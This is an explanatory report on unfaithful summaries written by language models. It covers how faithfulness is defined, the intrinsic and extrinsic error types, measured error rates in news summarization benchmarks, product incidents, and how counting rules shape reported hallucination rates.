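# Unfaithful summaries and unsupported additions in text that language models write from a given document

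## What makes a summary unfaithful to its source?

Large language models are programs that generate text, and they are commonly used to summarize existing text, such as a news story, a consultation with a doctor or a scientific paper. The source is the document, set of documents or transcript that the model receives. A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, so a single unsupported claim makes it unfaithful. Researchers call such a claim a hallucination, though *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the word often means any false statement by a model.

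Most of the research concerns abstractive summaries, which the model writes in new words. Extractive summaries consist of sentences copied from the source, which prevents many errors but not all.

### A small trial and six summaries of it

Here is an invented report of a drug trial, four sentences long:

> Researchers gave 48 women aged 60 to 75 with chronic insomnia either a new sleeping pill or a placebo for eight weeks. Women on the pill slept an average of 32 minutes longer per night than women on the placebo. The pill may help older women with insomnia, but only a larger trial can confirm this. Six of the 24 women on the pill reported dizziness in the morning.

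Only the first of these six summaries is faithful to it.

| Version | Summary | Comparison with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | In an eight-week trial among women aged 60 to 75 with chronic insomnia, those on a new sleeping pill slept on average 32 minutes longer per night than those on a placebo. The pill may help older women with insomnia. | Every claim has support. |
| Swapped number | Women on a new sleeping pill slept on average 48 minutes longer per night than women on a placebo. | The gain was 32 minutes; 48 is the number of women. |
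| Added fact | Women on a new sleeping pill, which acts on the brain's orexin system, slept on average 32 minutes longer per night than women on a placebo. | The report contains nothing about how the pill works. |
| Widened population | A new sleeping pill may help people with insomnia. | The claim covers older women only. |
| Reversed result | Women on a new sleeping pill slept on average 32 minutes less per night than women on a placebo. | They slept longer. |
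| Dropped hedge | A new sleeping pill helps older women with insomnia. | The pill *may* help them. |

All six read smoothly, and someone without the report could not pick out the good one. Even a reader with the report might miss the swapped number, because 48 appears in the report. A mechanical check that every figure in the summary appears in the source would not catch this error.

### How a model writes a summary

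A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The instruction and the source go in together. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible first token of the summary, the software picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), and the calculation runs again with that token added to the text, until the pick is a marker that ends the summary. For a source $X$ and a summary $S$ made of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the probability of the whole summary is

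$$p(S \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid X, s_{<t}),$$

where $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Suppose the summary of the trial has got as far as "slept on average". The tokens for 32 and for 48 both have some probability at this point, and a good model gives nearly all of it to 32. But nothing in the basic loop compares the finished sentence with the report. The source acts only through the probabilities, alongside whatever the model absorbed in training.

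*Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (Marfurt and Henderson, 2022) gives an example of how an unsupported phrase can arise during generation. In a summary by BART, a summarization model of the time, the probabilities were spread over many candidates at the first token of the unsupported phrase. They narrowed sharply after that, because the rest of the phrase was the obvious continuation of the first word.

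The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this on examples of the task, such as documents paired with human-written target summaries, called reference summaries. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of outputs to favour the one marked better. *TrueBrief* (2026), for instance, builds such pairs by planting errors in good summaries. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable.

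None of these stages trains the model to be faithful unless somebody builds faithfulness into the examples or the reward. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that fine-tuning rewards the model for matching the reference summary word by word, which does not necessarily reward it for keeping to the document.

### When does a source support a claim?

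A summary is usually considered unfaithful if it makes a claim that its source does not entail. A source entails a claim if a reader who accepts the source must also accept the claim. It is less clear how strong that "must" should be. Under strict logic, "There are Algerians in Paris" does not entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country, but readers would not fault a summary for making that inference.

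Research on language technology therefore adopted a looser test. The *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines* from NIST, the US standards institute, count a text as entailing a claim if a typical human reader would infer that the claim is most likely true. The guidelines applied this test to summarization, using claims no longer than a clause. In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues found two faults in such definitions. From "John entered a million-ticket raffle", any reader would infer that John most likely lost, yet the sentence leaves open who won. From "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath", it follows that Charles has no extreme fear of bathing, but hardly any reader would think of it. They proposed asking instead whether a typical reader would be *justified* in inferring the claim itself, rather than that the claim is likely true.

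The raffle case matters most for summaries because language models are very good at producing likely details, which the looser definition would accept. It is reasonable to guess that a sleeping pill acts on the orexin system, but the trial report gives no grounds to infer it.

Korman and colleagues also define entailment relative to a group of readers, since a chemist can draw inferences from a text on iron compounds that most people cannot. This leaves some room for interpretation, and researchers still disagree about how to treat additions that general knowledge would confirm.

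A text is faithful to its source if the source entails every claim in the text. Evaluators apply this definition almost word for word. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its judge model (a model that decides whether a source supports a text) to accept a sentence as faithful only if the document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The trial summary with the added fact fails this test because the source doesn't support one subordinate clause.

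### Faithful is not the same as true

Factuality is separate from faithfulness. A claim is factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model answers "Paris" from this document, its answer is factual but unfaithful. With other documents and answers, a claim can be faithful but false, both faithful and factual, or neither.

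| Place of the 2024 Games in the source | Place in the model's text | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Mars | Mars | Yes | No |
| Mars | Paris | No | Yes |
| Paris | Cape Town | No | No |

A model can faithfully summarize a false claim, as in the second row, without endorsing it. Korman and colleagues note that one can infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "the moon is made of green cheese" while believing neither. A faithful summary reports what follows from the source, and a careful one can attribute the claim to the source. A summary that silently replaced Mars with Paris would hide a gross error in the document, which may be the most useful thing for the reader to know about it.

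The third row also covers true additions, which in practice are harder to notice than corrections. Maynez and colleagues discuss a news article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but one model and the journalist who wrote the reference summary both correctly gave it as 2016. By the definition above, both added an unsupported claim.

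A reader needs only the source and the summary to judge faithfulness, whereas judging factuality requires some authority on the facts, which may be hard to find or itself contested.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

An unfaithful claim is either an intrinsic hallucination, which misstates or contradicts the source's content, or an extrinsic hallucination, which adds something the source neither contains nor implies, even if it is true. Maynez and colleagues introduced these definitions for summaries, based on where the material came from. In one of their examples, a model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which was intrinsic because the name and the office both appear in the article but the model combined them incorrectly. Another model gave Goldsmith the first name "Nigel", which was extrinsic because that name doesn't appear in the article.

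*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) classifies a sentence $s$ by its logical relation to the source document $D$. The sentence is supported if $D$ entails $s$, contradicting if $D$ entails the negation of $s$, and fabricated if $D$ entails neither and outside knowledge does not supply the missing support.

The two approaches mostly agree, but they classify one of Ding and colleagues' examples differently. A golf report describes a day with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record, and the summary credits one player for "tying the record" with his two. Every element of the claim comes from the report, so the error is intrinsic by the test of origin. The annotators labelled it fabricated because the report does not contradict it. In the trial example, the swapped number and the reversed result are intrinsic under either approach. The report does not contradict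 the widened population or the dropped hedge, but both are intrinsic in the sense used here because they misstate a claim in the report.

Published figures need some care for this reason, and the definitions have since changed further. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's *training data* and counts everything the input does not support as intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same scheme. *FaithBench*, by Bao and colleagues, reserves "extrinsic" for additions that are also not factual. So the orexin clause is extrinsic under the 2020 definition and intrinsic under *HalluLens*, while its label under *FaithBench* depends on whether the pill really works that way.

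### What a summary may leave out

The faithful summary of the trial doesn't mention that six women felt dizzy, which could be the most important fact in the report for someone about to take the pill. It is still faithful because every claim it makes follows from the source.

By convention, and with good reason, omissions don't make a summary unfaithful. Every summary omits most of its source, so a rule against omission would make every summary unfaithful. Which omissions matter depends on the reader, and judgments about this are unstable. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two leading models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. Without a written rubric, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric, a different pair of models reached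 0.66.

Omissions are also hard to check because the summary contains no text to compare with the source. Fox and colleagues gave judge models pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single planted flaw. Across eight designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered claim, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

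Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, try to get round this by altering the source. If "dizziness" is changed to "nausea" in the trial report and the summary is kept fixed, a summary that mentions dizziness should become much less probable under the formula above, while the probability of one that leaves it out should hardly change. They tested this on 160 summaries, half of them with an omission, and measured the AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly drawn summary with an omission as more suspect than a randomly drawn one without (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 across four models, against 0.64 for the best method that only compared texts. However, it was only around 0.6 once they corrected for the effect of merely rewording the source. The signal seems promising but still heavily dependent on wording.

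Some researchers also count misleading selection as unfaithful. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 summaries made entirely of text copied from news articles. In 4.9% of them, the annotators found the selection misleading even without dangling pronouns or broken connections. One summary, about an eating contest, could make readers think that the football players and wrestlers had won it. Checking whether the source entails the summary does not detect this problem, and most counts of unfaithful summaries leave it out.

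Leaving out a qualifier is different because it changes the claim that remains. Some deletions weaken the claim and are safe, because if the women slept 32 minutes longer, they slept longer. Others strengthen it. Without its first four words, "Nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" also covers schools that did badly. Removing "may" from the trial report's third sentence turns a possibility into a finding, and removing "older women" extends the claim to people nobody tested.

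A claim can follow from one sentence of a source but not from the source as a whole, so faithfulness depends on the whole source. Korman and colleagues explain that additional text can cancel an entailment. "And the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy, until the next sentence reads "But not really". Ding and colleagues' annotation rules reflect this by treating anything a document attributes to an anonymous source as uncertain and marking a summary that states it flatly as unsupported. People also turn uncertain statements into definite ones. In the clinician-written notes that Fox and colleagues checked against transcripts, "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

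## What errors appear in machine-written news summaries?

Most early research on unfaithful summaries used news, because news sites publish hundreds of thousands of articles that already carry a short summary, and models can learn from these pairs without anyone writing new ones. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab) cites earlier studies that found unsupported content in around 30% of generated summaries. The first large count, in 2020, found a much higher rate.

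### The first large count

The count used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018). Every BBC article opens with a one-sentence introduction, typically written by the article's author, according to *What is this Article about?* (2019), a later paper on the dataset. In XSum, that sentence is the reference summary, and the rest of the article is the text to be summarized.

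Maynez and colleagues compared four systems that had learned from about 204,000 of these pairs:

- PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words directly from the article.
- TConvS2S, a convolutional network that also receives information about the article's topics.
- TranS2S, a transformer (the design behind today's language models) that started from random weights.
- BertS2S, a similar transformer that started from the weights of BERT, a pre-trained model.

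They dropped a fifth system, based on an early GPT model, after it did badly on automatic scores.

They drew 500 random articles from XSum that the systems had not seen and collected five summaries of each, one from each of the four systems and one written by the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked every stretch of the summary that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary was counted as containing unsupported text only if all three annotators gave the same label to at least one of its words. Agreement on the labels was substantial (Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 to 0.73).

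| Summary by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic, but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| The journalist | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

*All figures are shares of the 500 summaries from each system or from the journalists.*

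The journalists' sentences were unfaithful to their articles about as often as the machines' were, but the journalists seldom misstated what was in the article. Some of their misstatements, called intrinsic errors, were harmless. For instance, a journalist might write "President Obama" when the article mentioned Barack Obama and the office of the President without connecting the two. The systems misstated the article more than twice as often, and their errors were less benign. In one TConvS2S summary, a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine".

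PtGen had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations but the most intrinsic ones. Its ability to copy words from the document seems to have reduced only the extrinsic kind, because a system can copy the right words and still combine them wrongly.

The last column comes from a second round, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google to decide whether each unfaithful machine summary was true. Of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, only about one in ten were judged true for BertS2S, the best system here, and about one in thirty for PtGen. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and left them out of this round. That presumption is fair, and it points to the dataset's main problem, which is that systems learned from the journalists to add details but lacked the knowledge the journalists drew on.

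The pass rate is also low partly because the test was strict. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed that every addition in it was true.

### Why XSum invites additions

Journalists have no reason to repeat an article's introductory sentence straight afterwards, so removing that sentence to use as the summary can leave the article without basic facts. The Zac Goldsmith article lost the election year this way. It now begins with "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP" and does not name him until further down. A system trained on this pair learns to add a year that does not appear in its input.

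CNN/DailyMail, the other standard dataset of the time, has less of this problem. Its references are the bullet-point highlights that the two news sites print alongside their articles, and these mostly repeat the article's content. Durmus and colleagues found that 71% of the three-word sequences in CNN/DailyMail references do not occur in the article, compared with 96% in XSum. For single words, the shares were 12% and 39%.

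How much systems copied from the article depended on the dataset they were trained on. When trained on CNN/DailyMail, the pointer-generator copied about 70% of its sentences from the article, either as whole sentences or as unbroken pieces of one, and only 7% of its three-word sequences were new. The same design trained on XSum never copied sentences this way, and 91% of its three-word sequences were new.

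Durmus and colleagues then asked people whether the sentences were faithful. They set aside sentences copied word for word, which would nearly always pass, and scored each remaining sentence by the share of annotators who called it faithful. The pointer-generator averaged 70% on CNN/DailyMail and 40% on XSum. BertSum, which builds on BERT, averaged 95% on CNN/DailyMail and 61% on XSum. They concluded that unfaithful sentences become more common as summaries copy less.

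The comparison between datasets supports this, but XSum's references differ from CNN/DailyMail's in two ways: they use new words, and they contain facts that the article lacks. It is therefore hard to say how much of the drop in faithfulness comes from rewording. The pattern doesn't hold within CNN/DailyMail. The BertSum sentences that people judged had three times as many new three-word sequences as the pointer-generator's (39% against 13%) but were far more faithful, so a better model can evidently reword more and still make fewer errors.

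Systems trained on CNN/DailyMail more often contradicted the article, while those trained on XSum more often invented details. One CNN/DailyMail article reported that the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, had just died at 117. The summary gave her birth date as the date of her death. An XSum article reported that the basketball player Lamar Odom's condition was unknown, but the summary described him as "found dead in a helicopter crash".

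### Seven types of error

The labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe little of what went wrong in a sentence, so Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) divided errors into seven types in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. They call these factual errors, but they measured them against the article, so this report calls them errors of faithfulness.

The examples all concern one short text. It reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce the vaccine, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, and then run successful trials. The text also says that scientists thought a COVID-19 vaccine was unlikely to be ready in the year the text was written, although trials had begun.

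Three annotators judged every sentence of 2,250 summaries by majority vote. The summaries came from five systems on CNN/DailyMail and four on XSum. The table gives the share of *faulty* summaries that contained each type of error. The columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding and because one summary can contain several errors.

| Error | Example | All systems | BART, CNN/DailyMail | BertS2S, XSum |
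|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine. | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Wrong entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. | 36% | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. | 13% | 8% | 23% |
| Unclear or wrong reference | "They say" a vaccine is unlikely, with nobody for "they" to refer to. | 10% | 33% | 0% |
| Wrong link between statements | Scientists run successful trials, then sequence the DNA. | 3% | 4% | 0% |
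| Not in the article | China has already started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. | 27% | 17% | 38% |
| Meaningless grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." | 12% | 17% | 3% |

Wrong entities were the most common error overall. Material from outside the article (extrinsic hallucination) came second, mostly in XSum. The zeros for BertS2S mean little because a one-sentence summary has no other sentence to link or refer to.

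BART made fewer errors than the older systems, and its errors look milder. About a quarter of its summaries were faulty, compared with three quarters for the oldest recurrent network. A third of BART's faulty summaries had a pronoun or similar phrase that referred to the wrong thing or to nothing. The true share may be higher, because annotators who have just read the article know who "they" are and can easily miss that the summary doesn't identify them. BART's error breakdown is also based on only about 60 faulty summaries, so small differences between error types are probably noise.

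In total, 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries contained an error. Pagnoni and colleagues took their XSum summaries from the outputs that Maynez and colleagues had collected, but they found errors in 84% of BertS2S's summaries, compared with 73% in the earlier study. The two samples did not contain all the same articles, but much of the gap is probably because Pagnoni and colleagues counted an error when two of three annotators marked one, while the earlier study required all three. Hallucination rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to count errors.

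### Additions that are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022) soon contradicted the finding that nearly all extrinsic hallucinations were false. In *Hallucinated but Factual!*, they examined 800 XSum summaries by BART, counting entities (names, places, dates and numbers) instead of whole summaries, and looked up every entity that the article did not support.

| Entity in the summary | Number | Share |
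|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported, and false or unconfirmed | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misstated from the article | 55 | 1.9% |

About half of the unsupported entities were correct. In one summary, BART correctly expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. In another, about the anniversary of a siege in a Sydney café, it called the café the "Waverley cafe", but the siege took place at the Lindt Cafe.

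This half is not directly comparable with the one in ten for BertS2S. Counting by entity credits a true addition even when the same summary contains a false one, whereas Maynez and colleagues would have failed the whole summary. BART was also a stronger model with more pre-training, which presumably gave it more factual knowledge. Both differences raise the share of true additions, and the two studies don't provide a way to separate their effects.

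Counting entities can also miss errors. One of the paper's examples of a true addition is a summary in which "Oscar-winning actress Keira Knightley" marries a British musician in France. The article gave neither the groom's nationality nor the country, but Cao and colleagues confirmed that both were correct. (France is arguably not an addition, since most readers would infer it from the article's "Mazan, Provence".) However, Knightley had been nominated for an Oscar but had not won one, which the paper's note on the example doesn't mention.

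Cao and colleagues also found that BART's true and false additions differ in a way that software can measure. For an entity $e$ in a summary, with $c$ as the other words of the summary and $S$ as the source, they estimated two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{post}}(e) = P(e \mid c, S).$$

An entity's prior probability is how predictable it is from the summary alone, and its posterior probability is how predictable it is from the summary and article together. False additions mostly scored near zero on both. True additions tended to have a high posterior, much like supported entities. For example, an article about asylum quotas and a Mr Juncker makes "Jean-Claude" very likely without stating it. A simple classifier that used both probabilities and whether the entity appears in the article separated true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared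 with 81% for treating every entity missing from the article as false. On the narrower question of whether the article supports an entity, both methods reached 93%, so the probabilities added nothing.

### What instruction tuning changed

All of these systems learned to summarize by imitating one dataset. From 2022, researchers could instead use plain words to ask a general language model for a summary. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that people strongly preferred the summaries GPT-3 wrote from a bare description of the task. These summaries also didn't have the poor faithfulness typical of systems trained on the standard datasets.

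In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers judge whether each summary was faithful, using 100 articles per dataset. The strongest model, Instruct Davinci, was a version of GPT-3 further trained on many tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning). Pegasus and Brio were the best systems of the older type.

| Summary by | Faithful, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful, XSum |
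|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci, instruction only | 99% | 97% |
| Instruct Davinci, after five reference summaries | 98% | 77% |
| GPT-3 of the same size without instruction tuning | 76% | 80% |
| Pegasus | 97% | 57% |
| Brio | 94% | 58% |
| Reference summaries | 84% | 37% |

On CNN/DailyMail, the older systems were already nearly as faithful as Instruct Davinci, but on XSum they were far behind. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum articles with their reference summaries into the prompt as examples, Instruct Davinci's faithfulness on XSum dropped from 97% to 77% (second row of the table). Many of the errors measured in the 2020 study therefore probably came from imitating the reference summaries rather than from an inability to read the article.

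Two things may have raised the 97% figure. The crowdworkers seem to have been lenient, since they passed 37% of the XSum references, while Maynez and colleagues' annotators passed 23%. Instruct Davinci also copied heavily. Zhang and colleagues found that it paraphrased much less than freelance writers did, and evidence from Durmus and colleagues suggests that copying leads to fewer unfaithful statements.

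The improvement also applied to the easiest version of the task, a short summary of a short article. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (2024) describes research in which models still made factual errors when they had to follow specific instructions for the summary. All of these models are several generations old, and error rates for current models come from other tests.

### Errors in products

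Machine-written news summaries reached a very large audience in late 2024, when Apple's iPhones began condensing groups of notifications into a line or two. In December, one of these summaries, shown under the BBC's name, falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. In January 2025, another summary of a BBC notification stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when he had only won his semi-final. He won the final a few hours later, but the summary was still unfaithful to the notification. Later that month, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

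When a model summarizes a news notification, it has almost no text to misread, but the reader also has almost nothing to check the summary against. The summary replaces the headline and appears under the publisher's name.

Chatbots that answer questions about the news are harder to assess because they choose their own sources. A chatbot can give a wrong answer because it found an outdated article, relied on its training data, or misreported an accurate article. Only the last error is unfaithfulness to a source, but published error totals usually combine all three.

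The BBC ran a test of this kind in December 2024, which Elliott (2025), in *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, reported. As Owen (2025) describes it, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news, and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers. The headline figure, that 51% of answers had significant problems, covers much more than misreporting. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) lists two narrower ones:

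- 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong statements, numbers or dates.
- 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

The figure for quotations is clearer evidence, because anyone can compare a quotation with the article it supposedly comes from, whereas a wrong date in an answer that cites the BBC could have come from somewhere else. Press Gazette reported that Deborah Turness, then head of BBC News, also complained that assistants failed to tell opinion from fact and inserted their own opinions. Presenting a quoted opinion as fact is unfaithful to the source, but neither percentage measures it separately.

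A larger test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, followed in June and July 2025. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants in 14 languages. The EBU's press release, reprinted in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, reports major accuracy problems in 20% of answers, but this figure covers outdated information as well as invented details. Sourcing problems affected 31%. The BBC/EBU report highlights answers that attribute an incorrect claim to a publisher, but its overall results don't include a separate rate for them, so 31% is best read as an upper limit on that error.

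## When does an unsupported addition count as an error?

A hallucination rate depends on what researchers accept as support, whether they judge claims, sentences or whole summaries, and who does the judging.

### Additions that readers may welcome

Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench*, a benchmark (a fixed set of labelled examples for comparing systems), partly to separate harmful additions from harmless ones. Their annotators marked every suspect stretch of a summary with one of three labels:

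- Benign: clearly a hallucination, but one that general knowledge, common sense or logic supports and that a reader would accept or welcome.
- Questionable: people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- Unwanted: any other clear hallucination.

The benchmark contains 750 summaries: ten models from 2024 each summarized the same 75 short passages. Bao and colleagues deliberately chose difficult passages, keeping those for which five automatic detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. The rates below are much higher than a random sample would give. Each summary takes the worst label given to any part of it.

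| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1st) | 53% (joint 1st) | 67% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 53% (joint 1st) | 61% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (joint 3rd) | 55% (3rd) | 68% (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (joint 3rd) | 61% (4th) | 83% (7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% (6th) | 64% (5th) | 69% (4th) |

*Share of summaries that count as hallucinated, with the model's rank among the ten.*

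Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from joint third to seventh because a benign addition was the worst problem in 21% of its summaries. Each model wrote only 75 summaries, so small gaps mean little. For example, GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first column by three summaries.

Most of the eleven annotators were specialists in detecting hallucinations, but they found the task hard. Two or three annotators labelled each summary independently and then discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes no better than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement). Afterwards, alpha was 0.75 for telling faithful summaries from unwanted hallucinations. It was 0.68 when benign was added as a third category. When questionable was the third category instead, and benign counted as faithful, it was 0.58.

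### Four borderline cases

Ding and colleagues considered "benign" too subjective, because it depends on how a reader would react. Their alternative is a category called Out-Dependent, for a sentence $s$ that the document $D$ does not entail by itself but does entail in combination with outside knowledge $E$:

$$D \nvDash s, \qquad D \cup E \vDash s.$$

Knowing what words mean does not count as outside knowledge. In one example, a golf report mentions that Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this a paraphrase, but a reader who doesn't know that Masters winners receive a green jacket couldn't confirm it from the report.

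The next table adapts four examples from Bao and colleagues' guidelines. Ding and colleagues did not label these examples, so the last column gives the labels their definitions seem to imply.

| Source | Summary | Bao and colleagues | Ding and colleagues' definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Model S is sold for $79k. | Model S is made by Tesla. | Benign | Out-Dependent |
| A train arrived 2 hours and 45 minutes behind schedule. | It arrived almost 3 hours behind schedule. | Questionable | Supported |
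| President Biden visited Japan today. | Joe Biden was in Japan today. | Benign | Out-Dependent |
| I ate a lot for lunch. | Overeating causes obesity. | Benign | Out-Dependent |

The Tesla inference is obvious to anyone who knows that Tesla makes cars, although the sentence could in principle be about a person named Tesla selling a car.

An exact unit conversion is not an error under any definition. If the document says the sleeping-pill trial lasted eight weeks, a summary can say it lasted 56 days. Rounding is less clear, because whether "almost 3 hours" is accurate enough depends on what the reader needs the number for. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) treat a summary that gives 1000 for a source's 1000.3 as ambiguous if the context doesn't seem to require precision.

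Adding "Joe" to "President Biden" is harmless because there has only been one President Biden. Expanding "President Bush" to a full name is riskier because the model has to choose between two men, and the source may not make clear which one is meant.

Unlike the other examples, the sentence about obesity reports nothing from the source. It still counts as Out-Dependent because outside knowledge entails it, with or without the document. The category therefore includes both using outside knowledge to interpret the source, as with the green jacket, and adding a true fact that the source doesn't contain, and the two seem worth separating.

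Ding and colleagues found that 74% of 2,044 sentences from several models were supported, 15% were unfaithful and 9% were Out-Dependent. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 16% were Out-Dependent or had several plausible readings. Its error rate is therefore about 6% or 22%, depending on whether those borderline sentences count as errors.

Readers also miss some of these cases. One passage in *FaithBench* says a Booker Prize shortlist is from the prize's 46th year. A summary called it the 2014 prize, and every annotator accepted it. Ding and colleagues relabelled the sentence as Out-Dependent because the passage doesn't give the year.

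### Should true additions count?

The case for counting unsupported additions as errors, even when they are true, is that readers cannot tell which parts of a summary came from the source. A doctor who reads that the sleeping pill "acts on the brain's orexin system" may assume that the trial report describes how the pill works. Even if the claim is true, the doctor is wrong about what the report contains. Readers also cannot tell false additions from true ones, and only about half of the unsupported entities that Cao and colleagues checked in BART's summaries were true.

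One argument against counting every unsupported addition as an error is that users often value the knowledge and reasoning that models add, as Bao and colleagues point out. Someone who doesn't follow golf learns more from "won the Masters six times" than from "collected his sixth green jacket". A strict count also gives an added "Joe" the same weight as a reversed trial result, so a high error rate may be a poor measure of how much harm the summaries would do.

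Much of this disagreement is about how the rate will be used. The strict count seems right when people will read the summary instead of the document, as they often do with medical records. For a general reader, the permissive count is closer to what matters. Publishing both counts, as Bao and colleagues did, avoids the choice. A model could also address most of the objection behind the strict count by marking its additions as background from outside the source.

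### From claims to summaries

The size of the unit matters at least as much as the definition of support. A single sentence usually makes several claims. For *Averaging Bias*, researchers used a model to split sentences from two datasets into separate claims and got about five per sentence, so a four-sentence summary makes about 20. If each claim has an independent probability $p$ of being wrong, the probability that at least one of $n$ claims is wrong is

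$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With an error rate of 2% per claim, this gives:

| Unit | Claims | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 1 | 2% |
| One sentence | 5 | 10% |
| A four-sentence summary | 20 | 33% |
| A fifteen-sentence summary | 75 | 78% |

The same model could truthfully be described as getting 98% of its claims right or a third of its summaries wrong. Longer summaries also look worse even when the error rate per claim is the same.

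The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, fewer summaries are affected, and if they all fall in a few summaries that are wrong throughout, only 2% of summaries are affected. Ding and colleagues found that a sentence was not noticeably more likely to be unfaithful when the one before it was, so independence is probably a fair approximation for short summaries.

GPT-5's 6% error rate is per sentence, while GPT-4o's 40% is per summary. Ding and colleagues took their passages from *FaithBench*, and their summaries averaged five sentences. If errors are independent, a 6% rate per sentence would put at least one error in about 27% of five-sentence summaries. That is still lower than GPT-4o's 40%, but the difference is much smaller than the one between 6% and 40%.

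### Do annotators apply the strict rule?

A summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, but many benchmarks provide just one human label for the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* tests whether these labels follow that rule. Suppose a judge model scores three sentences as 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means faithful. Under the rule, the summary gets the minimum score, 0, and fails. An annotator who goes by overall impression judges it closer to the mean, 0.67, and may let it pass.

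The researchers had five judge models score every sentence in four benchmarks, then checked whether the minimum or the mean sentence score correlated better with the existing label. The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. For the largest judge on HaluEval, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. With strict annotators and perfect judges, the minimum would match the labels exactly.

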